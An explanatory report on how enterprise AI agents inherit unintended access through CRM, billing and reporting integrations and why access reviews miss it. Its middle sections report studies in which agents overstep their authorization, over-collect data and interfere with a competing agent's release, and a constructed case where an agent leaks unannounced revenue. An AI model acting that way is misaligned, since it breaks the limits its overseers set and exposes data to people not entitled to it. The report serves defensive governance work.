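People in the industry call it oversharing when an assistant shows an employee something she should not see, and they disagree about how much the assistant is to blame. Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, argues that Copilot only reveals what people could already open, often through forgotten sharing links or folders that inherited the wrong permissions. It quotes Michal Pisarek as saying that Copilot exposes governance that was already broken.

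Orchestry benefits when companies worry about old permissions, but its argument is sound for files stored in Microsoft 365. A payroll spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open belongs to every employee's E, whether or not the company buys an assistant. Correcting the folder's permissions would fix this and also protect the spreadsheet from anyone browsing by hand.

The argument on the other side is that obscurity had been limiting the real exposure. An employee once had to know that the folder existed, or come across it by chance. With an assistant, she may only have to ask what people in her department earn. Suppose n employees can open the spreadsheet and each has a probability p of finding it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

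1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 employees and a p of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 26%. If an assistant raises p to 1 in 50, the chance is over 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk can rise sharply even if no permissions change.

Both sides can be right, because one describes what people can open and the other describes how likely they are to open it. The likelihood matters more to a company deciding when to switch on an assistant. Obscurity is poor protection against someone searching on purpose, as the Drift thief was, but most employees aren't looking for their colleagues' salaries. An assistant removes that obscurity, so a company that switches one on before fixing its permissions will be worse off until it fixes them.

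Copilot still leaves some widely shared files hard to find. Microsoft 365 lets people create links that open a file for anyone in the company. *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, explains that an employee gains access to the file only when she uses the link, and Copilot can't draw on it for her until then. A careless link from years ago may therefore expose less through Copilot than its settings suggest.

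With connectors, however, an assistant can create new access, contrary to the claim that it creates none. If Copilot gives a sales representative a customer's credit limit that Salesforce would have hidden from her, she gains access. So does a salesperson who finds records through an outdated list, or anyone who finds a private lead.

Whether the credit limits belong to U depends on who decided to include them. Microsoft tells the Copilot administrator to confirm with the Salesforce administrator that a restricted field is safe to share widely before adding it to the index. If she skips this step, the representatives can read the field without the agreement of anyone responsible for the CRM. Developers can also connect AI agents to the index, and those agents will use the same access lists, including any mistakes in them.

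## 2025 to 2026: AI agents inherit the access of integrations

An AI agent can open a customer record only through an account that has access to it. In 2025 and 2026, software vendors let companies connect agents in much the same ways as integrations, often through accounts, groups and roles the companies already had. An agent's access therefore depends mainly on whose authority it uses: that of the person asking, the person who built the agent, an integration account, or the agent's own identity.

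### The user's authority

In Salesforce, an employee agent runs under the login of the person it is helping. Salesforce says a manager and a member of her team who use the same agent will each see only the data their own role allows.

Workday adds a further limit. In what Workday's *Setup Considerations* calls delegate mode, an agent can do something only if the user's permissions and the agent's own list of skills both allow it. If E(u) is the effective access of user u, and K is what the agent's skills cover, the agent's reach on her behalf is:

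E(u) ∩ K

An accountant who can approve supplier payments can't do so through an agent whose skills cover only leave requests and payslips.

Salesforce's *What Are CRM Integrated AI Agents?* (2026) argues that companies don't need separate controls for agents that run inside the CRM, because the existing ones "extend automatically" to them. The agents do inherit the existing limits, along with any mistakes in them. If a user's effective access includes invoices that nobody meant her to see, an agent acting for her can read them too.

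According to Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an agent that a user connects to the CRM for one task often receives all her permissions and keeps them for every later task. These may include permissions she rarely uses, such as the right to change any customer's record. Auth0 has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for narrowing such grants, but its description fits how broad OAuth tokens work.

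### The creator's authority

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can connect it to another system with her own credentials. When a colleague uses the agent, that system checks the maker's permissions instead of his. Microsoft warns that he might retrieve data or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

This resembles the shared stored connections in Power Apps, except that Tom had to build a second app to read all of Maria's invoices, while with an agent he might only have to ask for them.

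By default, makers can choose whether an agent uses their own credentials or those of the person using it. An administrator can turn off the option to use makers' credentials, and every agent in the affected environment then asks its users to sign in. But agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to sign in. A company that relies on an agent to chase late payments overnight therefore has a reason to leave the option on.

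### An integration account's authority

An agent outside the CRM usually gets its data through an integration. According to Salesforce, such an agent reads only what somebody has configured the integration to pull. A narrow integration is good for security, but Salesforce presents this limit as a weakness because it sells agents that run inside its CRM.

Inheriting an integration's access causes problems when that access is broad. A nightly job that copies invoices writes them to only one place, but an agent on the same account can use any of those invoices to answer a question from anyone who can talk to it.

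Vendors' broad scopes make this worse. Auth0 describes a hypothetical support agent that should issue only small goodwill refunds. The billing system has a single scope for making changes, so granting it also lets the agent cancel any subscription and change any customer's payment method. If a customer with a $10,000 order asks for a full refund, the billing system's permissions don't stop the agent from paying it. As with Xero's old scopes, the company knowingly granted this access, so the excess is part of A.

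### The agent's own identity

An agent can also have its own account. In Workday's ambient mode, used for background tasks, an agent acts under its own account, and the system checks only that account's permissions. Workday recommends separate accounts for an agent that uses both modes. Workday's audit log shows whether the agent was acting alone or for a particular user.

ServiceNow sells software for handling requests inside companies, such as for a new laptop. By default, its AI agents run with the permissions of the person who starts them. An administrator can instead have an agent run as an "AI user", whose roles stay the same no matter who starts the agent and may give it more access than that person has. Separate rules determine who may start the agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* stresses that these rules do not limit what the agent can access once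 it is running.

It is easy to confuse the setting for who can start an agent with the setting for what its AI user can read. If an administrator lets any signed-in employee start an agent whose AI user can read all supplier contracts, any of them can get information from those contracts by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

### Permissions inherited from a template

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in a company's directory. A company may want dozens of similar agents, so Microsoft lets developers create them from a template called an agent identity blueprint. Permissions reach an agent in the following way:

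1. The developer lists the permissions that the agents need. This list grants nothing, but an administrator can review it.
2. The developer also lists the applications whose permissions the agents may inherit.
3. An administrator in the company approves permissions for the blueprint.
4. Someone creates agents from the blueprint.
5. When an agent requests a token, Microsoft combines the permissions it inherits with any that an administrator has granted to that agent directly.

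Let B be the permissions that the administrator approved for the blueprint, H the permissions that belong to applications on the inheritance list, and G those granted to one agent directly. That agent's permissions are then:

(B ∩ H) ∪ G

One approval for a blueprint covers all its agents, including any created later. Microsoft designed this so that administrators would not have to approve the same permissions again for each business unit. The controls are coarse, because for each application agents inherit either all the approved scopes or none, and the same goes for roles. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* explains that under the "all" setting, agents also receive anything an administrator later approves for the blueprint.

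Suppose a company has made 12 agents from one blueprint. One of them prepares forecasts, so an administrator approves permission to read financial reports. If the reporting application is on the inheritance list, the other 11 agents gain the same permission. Their owners can't see the change on the agents' entries in Microsoft's admin centre, because inherited permissions appear only in the tokens that the agents receive when they run.

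These permissions mostly belong to A when judged by what an approver could have learned, because Microsoft's documentation clearly explains that future agents will inherit them. The approval is still weak, since the administrator may have been thinking of one agent and never have heard of the others.

Compass Security (2026) tested Entra Agent ID and found that one agent's permissions can be spread over several objects, so anyone who wants to know what the agent can do has to check all of them. It also found no restriction on giving agents powerful roles over a company's cloud resources, including Owner.

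Microsoft suggests leaving an application off the inheritance list if an agent needs high privileges in it. Each installation then requires a fresh decision. Microsoft also advises companies to record why they made each permission inheritable and who approved it.

### Workday's Financial Audit Agent

Auditors test a company's accounts by choosing a sample of transactions and asking for the documents behind each one. Workday's Financial Audit Agent collects these documents for purchases and supplier payments. According to Workday's *Get 450 Hours Back*, customers have used it to build evidence packages in 75% less time. The agent can only read financial data and has no access to personnel records.

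Before an accountant can use the agent, she needs permission to view and change audit requests, as well as some access to supplier invoice data. Workday says that the agent operates on her behalf, but it applies her permissions at different points:

- The agent retrieves objects that she has access to, presumably meaning invoices and similar records.
- It retrieves all the supporting documents that she requests without checking whether she has access to them. Workday checks this later, when she tries to view them in the results.

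Suppose a user can open invoices but not supplier contracts, and she asks the agent for 25 invoices with their contracts. The agent retrieves all 50 documents. When she opens the results, Workday shows her the invoices but withholds the contracts. Her effective access hasn't grown, but the agent has handled documents she isn't allowed to read. A strict version of E(u) ∩ K would have stopped the agent from retrieving the contracts.

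A plausible reason for this design is that the evidence would look incomplete if the agent skipped every contract the accountant couldn't open, even though the company had all of it. Other people who use the agent can see her request, and a colleague with broader access could review the contracts. Since Workday documents this design, a company that turns on the agent has approved it in the sense used here.

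The arrangement depends on the later check, which works as long as people read the documents inside Workday. But the agent can compile documents into a package for auditors and other outsiders, and Workday's permissions can't control who reads a file once somebody emails it. A company would benefit from testing whether a package can include documents that the accountant who requested it could not open.

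### A constructed example with CRM, billing and reporting

The following example is invented, but real products allow each step. A software company wants an agent to prepare a weekly list of stalled deals. The head of sales operations approves it to read only account and opportunity records in the CRM. The agent has its own identity in the company's directory. It also has a general search tool that works in any application the agent's identity can open.

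1. The CRM administrator adds the agent to a group called Sales Operations, whose members can read all accounts and opportunities.
2. The billing system has a role mapping that makes everyone in this group a billing viewer. The agent can now read invoices (i).
3. Each night, a job adds all billing viewers to a workspace in the reporting tool. The agent can now read the workspace's reports on late payments (p).
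4. The same workspace holds a dataset that refreshes with a finance administrator's credentials. It includes revenue for the quarter that has just ended (q), which the company will not announce for another three weeks. Nobody has added a row filter, so the agent can read the figures.

| Link | Who approved it | What they thought they were granting | A | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent joins the CRM group | CRM administrator, at the request of the head of sales operations | Access to accounts and opportunities | a, o | a, o | Nothing |
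| The group maps to the billing viewer role | Billing manager, two years earlier | A way for six salespeople to check whether customers had paid | a, o | a, o, i | i |
| Billing viewers join the reporting workspace | Reporting administrator | Reports on late payments for the billing team | a, o | a, o, i, p | i, p |
| The dataset refreshes with the finance administrator's credentials | Finance administrator | An up-to-date revenue report for the finance team | a, o | a, o, i, p, q | i, p, q |

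The rows follow the path outwards from the agent, but the last three links existed before the agent arrived, so it gained all this access soon after the CRM administrator added it to the group. Each approver made a sensible decision about the system they managed. The group's description mentions only the CRM, so the head of sales operations could not have learned about the invoices from it. If it had mentioned billing, the invoices would arguably belong to A, but the late payment reports and the revenue figures would still belong to U.

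A week later, a sales manager asks the agent why so many deals stalled last quarter. The agent searches for anything relevant and finds the revenue dataset. It writes a summary that includes the company's total revenue for the quarter and posts it in a channel that 40 salespeople read. Every system checked the agent's account and correctly found that it had permission. If the company is publicly traded, those salespeople now know its results two weeks before the public does.

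Running the agent with the sales manager's own permissions might have prevented this, because the agent could not have read the dataset unless she belonged to the Sales Operations group. But if a member of that group had built the agent with her own credentials, it could have reached the dataset by the same path. Using the user's permissions is safer only when the user's effective access is limited to what the user should have.

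The links also differ in how much access they give the agent. Without the role mapping to billing, the agent would lose access to the invoices, the late payment reports and the revenue figures. If the finance administrator moved the dataset to another workspace, the agent would lose access to the revenue figures but not the invoices.

No company appears to have publicly reported an incident with exactly this chain of CRM, billing and reporting systems. The lack of reports is weak evidence about how common such chains are, because no access check fails and companies rarely announce that an employee saw data they shouldn't have. The individual links are well documented, but the evidence that agents misuse such access is less direct, and much of it comes from simulations.

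### Access that widens in ordinary operation

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports three faults in an AI platform that a business was already using, none of which involved an attacker.

- **Falling back to wider access.** Users worked in separate workspaces. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to her workspace, it silently gave the session a platform-wide scope instead. Later requests then reached data outside the workspace.
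- **Reporting success after a failure.** The function for entering a workspace reported success even if it had not managed to tie the session to it. The user believed that her work was confined to the workspace when it was not.
- **Unverified components.** Some agents ran in containers, which are self-contained packages of software, and the platform had no proof of where these came from. Someone could have built a container from unverified software and still given it valid credentials.

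The engineers fixed the workspace faults by refusing entry whenever the tie failed, and they started building the containers from verified components.

The workspace faults are good evidence that competent people can widen access by accident. Letting users continue after a minor error is usually good design, but here it removed a limit on what they could read. Users had the extra access only while the error lasted, so someone who checked their permissions at another time would have found nothing wrong. The container fault is weaker evidence because its description shows only that someone could have had more access than intended, though Tallam counts it among the cases where someone did.

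Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system do not prove the paper's wider theory. The cases also do not show how often such faults occur or how much data people saw. All three arose inside a single platform, whereas the access in the constructed example passes between separate systems.

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) asked people who oversee AI in large companies about their concerns. They interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees feared that agents would operate with their creators' highest level of access. One of them, who works in healthcare, described a colleague who can read protected health information (PHI) and shares an agent she has built: "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent."

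This matches Microsoft's warning about makers' credentials, so the mechanism is real, but the interviewee was explaining how it could happen, not reporting a case. Ten interviews are too few to estimate how many companies have the problem, and the survey didn't measure that either. It asked executives which safeguards they considered important. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI.

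### Why an agent matters more than a person on the same path

The six salespeople in the constructed example could have read the revenue figures for two years. They probably never did, because they open the billing system to check a payment and have no reason to explore a reporting workspace. An agent with the same access is more likely to find the figures, partly because it searches more widely.

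*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) tested this with 648 simulated tasks. Each offered a permitted way to do the job and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the agent was supposed to use. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent can stay within its limits by using the contact record it has received, or exceed them by searching private CRM history and a manager's mailbox, without being asked, to improve the draft.

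Of the 13 models tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped their limits in 43% to 61% of runs. The most common fault was collecting too much data, usually fairly early in the task. Agents didn't generally need to overstep. In a comparison of eight of the models, 86% of the analysed tasks were completed within their limits in at least one run.

These figures would be far too high for ordinary office work, because Cao and colleagues deliberately put a temptation in every task. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found that the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them. But the agents' attempts to be helpful led to the kind of behaviour that would take a sales agent to a revenue dataset.

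An agent can also combine information from several sources. Tallam points out that someone may have permission to read each source but not be entitled to what the sources reveal together. The problem is older than AI, but agents make it harder because they may choose sources while they work, and the person who asked may not know which sources they used.

In the constructed example, removing the revenue dataset would not fully protect the quarter's results. The agent could still make a fair estimate by adding up the invoices and comparing them with the deals in the CRM. It would be rough, since the amount a company invoices in a quarter differs from the revenue it is allowed to count, but it could still be accurate enough to matter. The sets A and E don't capture this because they list what an account can read, not what somebody could work out from it.

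Agents also work at times when no person would. Workday's ambient mode is for scheduled tasks, and the company plans to have its audit agent test every transaction continuously instead of checking periodic samples. As with the payroll spreadsheet that 300 employees could open, many small chances add up to a large one. If each search has a hypothetical 1 in 2,000 chance of turning up the revenue figures, a salesperson who makes ten searches a month has about a 0.5% chance of finding them that month, while an agent that makes 4,000 has about an 86% chance.

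An agent may treat being able to do something as permission to do it. A salesperson who came across unreleased revenue figures would probably realise that she wasn't supposed to see them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) separates the actions a system permits, P, from those assigned to the agent, D. A violation is an action that is in P but not in D and that changes something.

In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each agent's written assignment covers only its own release, but its role also lets it cancel the other's jobs. Each of three models ran 52 episodes under each set of conditions. The tool for interfering with the other release was always available, but no model used it that way unless its list of possible actions included interfering. When the agents were competing and the list both included interfering and stated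 what the agent would gain, GLM-5 interfered in 18 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52.

Permission alone was therefore not enough to make these models overstep. The option also had to be visible to them, and they usually needed a reason to take it. A search tool that lists the revenue dataset among its results may have a similar effect, but this is a guess, because Kanchi studied competing agents that made changes, not agents that read reports.

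### Whether a well-instructed agent would use the path

A company could argue that the agent's inherited access doesn't matter if the agent follows its instructions. The head of sales operations can tell it to use only CRM accounts and opportunities, which would keep it from reading the revenue figures even if she doesn't know about the path to billing.

There is decent evidence that agents usually stay within their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The forbidden actions were deliberately left technically possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs and stayed within it in the rest, despite pressure from the tasks. Some newer models do better. In Kanchi's simulations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere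 with the other agent in any of 100 episodes.

However, those two models mostly explained that they held back because interference would be harmful or unfair, and much less often mentioned the limits of their assignment. Reading a revenue report while preparing a sales summary doesn't obviously hurt anyone, so a model that avoids harm might still read it. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority about as often when this caused direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it didn't (20.8%).

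Models can also stop following instructions during a task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) found that language models working with people on security tests did not consistently keep to explicit limits on which networks to test.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to give agents better instructions. It used 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), in which an agent can choose between ordinary tools and more powerful ones that the job does not require. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel software or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error the first time and works if the agent tries again.

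Parkinson and colleagues told some agents to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. With both measures, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without a powerful tool. In the best result, the share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, which means the agent still used a powerful tool or failed to finish in nearly half the scenarios. The researchers conclude that labels should supplement enforcement, not replace it.

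The agent in the constructed example would have less information than the agents in that test. Nobody has labelled the revenue dataset as off limits to sales, because the finance administrator believes only her team can open it. When a sales manager asks a question that the agent could answer from the dataset, the agent has to weigh a general instruction from last month against a specific request from someone it is supposed to help.

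Asking a person may help with such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that checked with the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Part of the difference may come from which agents asked and which tasks prompted them to ask. The sales manager also may not know the answer, because she has no more reason than the agent to know who approved its access to the dataset.

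Even a perfect instruction restricts only the agent that receives it. The account behind the agent still has the same access, so if somebody rewrites the instruction or connects a second agent to the account, a search can again return the revenue figures.

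## Why identity governance misses these paths

The sales agent in the constructed example can read its company's unannounced revenue, and the next quarterly access review would probably not remove that access. Each reviewer checks a list for one system, and the agent's entry on each list has a plausible explanation.

### What each reviewer sees

| Reviewer | Entry on the list | What the reviewer would have to know to object |
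|---|---|---|
| CRM owner | The agent belongs to Sales Operations | Membership also gives a role in the billing system |
| Billing owner | The agent is a billing viewer | The agent's sponsor approved access to CRM records only |
| Reporting owner | The agent is a member of the workspace | The agent doesn't work for the billing team, and the workspace holds the quarter's revenue |
| Head of sales operations, the agent's sponsor | The agent can read accounts and opportunities | The group has a meaning outside the CRM |

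The billing owner has the best chance of catching the problem, because an AI agent stands out among billing staff and six salespeople. But the mapping exists so that sales operations can check payments, so an agent that works for sales operations seems to belong there. The finance administrator, whose credentials refresh the revenue dataset, doesn't review the agent, and her own account passes review because she needs it.

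To find the fault, somebody would have to put the four entries side by side, and that is nobody's job.

### Entitlements and their consequences

Even a complete list of entitlements would leave out much of what matters. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes permissions from effects: "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence." It writes an effect as

e = (act, r, recipients, δ)

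where act is an action such as reading or disclosing, r is the resource, recipients are the people who receive it, and δ is an amount, such as a sum of money. The last two are optional. In the example, the entitlement is "member of the workspace". One of its effects is that 40 salespeople learn the quarter's revenue, and an ordinary review list has no column for recipients.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because she can, and its answers go to everyone in the channel. Her access and the list of channel members are both correct, so a reviewer could approve both without noticing that the agent can reveal salaries to the channel.

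Microsoft warned in July 2026 that an agent's integrations with email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can each look low-risk, but together they let the agent match up data from all four and take actions that "no one explicitly authorized as a whole". A reviewer who asks only whether the agent needs email may answer correctly but will miss what the combined access allows.

### Twenty-three items and 400 combinations

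Suppose a company has 10 CRM groups, 5 billing roles and 8 reporting workspaces. Its reviewers check each of them once:

10 + 5 + 8 = 23

A chain from the CRM to a report uses one group, one role and one workspace, so the number of possible chains is:

10 × 5 × 8 = 400

At two minutes each, the 23 items take about 45 minutes and the 400 chains take more than 13 hours. If the company adds a layer of six shared datasets, the list grows to 29 items and the number of possible chains grows to 2,400.

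These totals are maximums. If each group maps to one role and each role opens one workspace, only 10 of the 400 chains exist. Reviewers don't know which 10, because the mappings are in the settings of several products. But they only need to decide whether each CRM group should reach each workspace, which takes at most 80 decisions, and software could narrow these to the pairs that a chain connects. The number of possible chains is a good reason not to check them by hand, but it does little to justify leaving them unchecked.

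### Names that differ between systems

Reviewers also have to interpret names that other people chose. NetSPI's *Auditing Salesforce Permission Hierarchies with ForceHound* translates Salesforce's terms into those of a Microsoft directory. A profile is roughly equivalent to a primary role, and a permission set is roughly equivalent to membership of an additional group, but a Salesforce role has no direct equivalent.

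An agent with no role in Salesforce could still have a profile that lets it read every customer record, but a directory specialist who sees no role might conclude that it can't do much there. The role name "Viewer" is also an unreliable guide to access. In Power BI, row filters restrict Viewers but no other workspace role, while a billing product might use the word for someone who can read every invoice.

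### Accounts without an owner

Access reviews mostly rely on a manager who knows what work the account's user does. An integration account has no manager, and the person who set it up may have left the company.

Companies also disagree about who should be responsible for agents. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey that asked who mainly decides how agents sign in and what they can access. Of those surveyed, 28% named security teams, 21% developers and 19% IT. Only 9% named the identity and access team, which usually knows most about access reviews, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. In another survey, covered by SecurityBrief, 51% of organisations named unclear ownership and excessive permissions as their main problems with non-human accounts. The press release for that survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped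 to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), reports that 78% have no policies for creating AI identities.

The people who approve an agent may not know how sensitive its data is. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*, agents typically get access through the IT department alone. IT was the best informed about which data agents could reach, at 71%, compared with 47% for compliance and 39% for legal teams.

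An inventory can also list an account but not the agent using it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that unknown agents may inherit permissions through existing tools and service accounts. Suppose a developer connects an agent to the account that copies invoices into the reporting tool. At the next review, the billing owner renews the invoice integration because the month-end reports depend on it, which also renews the agent's access without her knowing that the agent exists.

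### Changes that nobody requests

GitLab's approval procedure for finance systems, like most, begins when somebody requests access. In the constructed example, the only request is for the CRM group. The billing role and the workspace membership follow automatically, so the owners of those systems have no request to approve or deny.

Access can also grow beyond what was approved even when people do request it. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended.

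Periodic reviews are too slow for either kind of change. Suppose reviewers export a list every T days, and an agent has some access for d days, starting at a random time. If d is shorter than T, the chance that the access appears on any list is:

d / T

If access is reviewed every 90 days, an agent that gains billing access for nine days has a 10% chance of appearing on the billing owner's list. Access that stays in place will appear at the next review, after 45 days on average, and reviewers then need time to decide. By then, an agent that searches thousands of times a month could have read a lot of billing data.

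In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied how the permissions of non-human accounts changed over time in one large customer's Microsoft Azure environment. In the paper's introductory example, an account has the weak Reader role today but previously held the stronger Contributor and Owner roles, so an auditor who looks only at its current role will rate it as low-risk. Parisel looked for sets of permissions that accounts keep moving between, particularly "ratchets", where an account can gain access in one step but can lose it only by passing through another state. Ratchets with the same structure recurred in 18 separate observation periods, and spotting one early predicted that it would persist, with no false positives.

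This is good evidence that a single snapshot can mislead. Parisel would score the account as an Owner even while it is only a Reader. That score may be sensible as a forecast, but it overstates E because the account doesn't have an Owner's permissions today. The data come from one customer and from roles within one platform, so we can't tell from them how often a change in a CRM alters access to billing.

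### Logs that name the wrong actor

A reviewer who suspects a problem can check the logs, but these often name only the integration or the person who set it up, as happened with Zoho's old link. In *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, an article from the accounting firm PwC, Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026) ask companies whether their records trace requests made by software to an individual, or whether everything "collapses to 'SYSTEM'".

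Microsoft adds that a log may show which tool an agent used without showing who authorised it, under what role, or whether the action was within the agent's assignment. An investigation can then stall even though no log entries are missing.

Poor logs also distort the reviews. If an agent starts using an integration account that the company no longer needs, the review list shows a recent date of last use, so the account looks active again and the reviewer has a reason to keep it.

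### Controls that existed only on the screen

Many financial controls restrict what people do on a screen. When a clerk enters an invoice, the software may reject an impossible date, hide some columns or send the invoice to a second person for approval. Stone and colleagues argue that companies have often built these checks into the user interface rather than the underlying system. An integration that writes directly to the system can therefore skip them.

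This argument matters more now that vendors are building products for agents to use without screens. In May 2026 Salesforce announced Headless 360, which makes all the platform's capabilities available to other software, including agents. An auditor who tests an approval rule by entering an invoice on the screen may find that it works, but the test doesn't show whether the rule also applies when an agent submits the same invoice through a programming interface.

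The PwC article describes this pattern from experience and gives no count of companies or failed controls. PwC also earns money from helping companies with controls. But anyone can check the claim by sending a test transaction through each route to see whether the approval step follows. Zoho's old link also supports the claim, because the CRM did not handle the accounting system's approval process correctly.

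The equivalent problem for data access is a column that a system hides on screen but returns through another interface. A reviewer may approve an agent because billing viewers can't see customers' bank details on their screens. The agent doesn't use the screen, so the bank details are safe only if the billing system also withholds them from its other interfaces.

### Segregation of duties across applications

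Software for segregation of duties has a similar blind spot when it checks one application at a time. Let F be a combination of duties that no single account should have, such as creating a customer, posting a sale and issuing a credit note. Let Dᵢ be the duties that an account can perform in application i. A check within one application looks for this:

F ⊆ Dᵢ

A check across all n applications looks for this:

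F ⊆ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ

Suppose an agent has three duties that no single identity is allowed to combine, with one in the CRM, one in the billing system and one in the ledger. A check that examines each system separately passes the agent all three times, while a check across the systems finds the forbidden combination.

The second check depends on linking the three accounts to the same agent. Software can match an employee's accounts through personnel records, usually by email address, but an agent has no personnel record. Its accounts might be called "crm-sync", "billing-api" and "svc-fin-02", and unless somebody has recorded the connection, the software will treat them as three unrelated accounts with one harmless duty each.

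Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. A company might assign customer creation to one agent and credit notes to another, but run both on a single service account. Because that account has permission for both duties, either agent can perform both.

Some duties don't appear as permissions. For example, an agent that can only edit deals in the CRM can create a sales order in another product through Chargebee's link, even if it has no account there. A complete check would have to add to D everything a link does in response to the agent's actions.

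PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". This is a reasonable description of the worst case. Those controls were designed on the assumption that fraud would usually require two people to cooperate, but an agent that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment needs nobody else. It might do so by mistake or because someone has tricked it, even if no employee is dishonest.

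### What the surveys measured

Several surveys suggest that companies know less about their agents than they think. Security vendors sponsored all the surveys whose sponsors are known, and the exact wording of the questions matters.

The largest sample comes from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets by Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Auditing every action is a much stricter test, because a manager may see which systems an agent connects to but be unable to reconstruct what it did there.

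Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 26% of the survey's respondents said that in the past year an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said they had seen AI access data it should not have reached. The second figure is closer to U, the unapproved reach, but it covers many different events. These could include an agent opening a badly shared folder in one system or using a connection that somebody set up against the rules.

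The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. According to the headline, 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". Respondents were asked whether they had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. A discovered agent is no longer unknown, so the 82% figure is evidence of how often inventories had been incomplete. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility, so at least half of all respondents must have reported both high confidence and the discovery of an unknown agent.

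The Cloud Security Alliance also found that 54% of organisations have between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. This figure is harder to interpret because the range covers both an organisation with one forgotten script and one with a hundred agents.

Baron's survey, also from January 2026, had 228 respondents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, commissioned it and helped to write the questionnaire. It asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, and respondents could evidently choose more than one answer:

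- 52% use an application or workload identity.
- 43% use a shared or generic service account.
- 36% give the agent its own dedicated identity.
- 31% let it act under a human user's identity.

The 43% figure refers to organisations that use shared accounts for at least some agents, not to the proportion of agents that run on them. The margin of error would be about six percentage points if the respondents were a random sample, but the report doesn't describe them as one.

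The survey's executive summary states that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" between human and agent activity. In the full results, however, the 68% are those who could not distinguish them "very clearly", so some may be able to tell the two apart reasonably well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, although most of those agreed only somewhat.

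Respondents were also asked how often agents inherit access originally intended for a human or another system, and 19% answered "often" and 33% "sometimes". Those answers would include agents that borrow an employee's login within a single CRM, so they don't show how many agents gain access in one system because of a grant in another. None of these surveys appears to have measured that, although this question comes closest.

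A better questionnaire would only partly help, because respondents can report only what they have noticed. A security manager who has never traced a path from a CRM group to a revenue dataset will say her company has no such problem. Such answers push the figures down, while a sponsor with a product to sell may choose questions that push them up, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. A proper estimate would require mapping the connections at a random sample of companies and comparing them with what each company had approved.

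### How an access graph finds a path

Software can build such a map as a graph, much like the ones that Gong and Qian used. The method works as follows:

1. For each system, a program called a collector or connector reads the lists of accounts, groups, roles and tokens, along with the resources they protect.
2. The software draws a point for each of these, including each dataset, and an arrow wherever one gives access to another.
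3. It joins the systems by adding an arrow for each role mapping, stored credential and data copy.
4. Starting from the agent, it follows the arrows and records everything it reaches.
5. It removes everything that somebody approved for the agent. What remains needs an explanation.

For the sales agent, the search follows the whole path to the revenue dataset. The reviewer sets aside the approved accounts and opportunities, which leaves three items to question, and can see which arrow leads to each.

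This search is much easier than the safety problem of the 1970s because it covers the permissions that exist today and doesn't have to predict future changes. A computer can follow the arrows in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. The subtraction may take more human effort. If the only approval is a ticket that reads "CRM access for deals agent", someone has to translate it into actions and resources before the software can subtract it.

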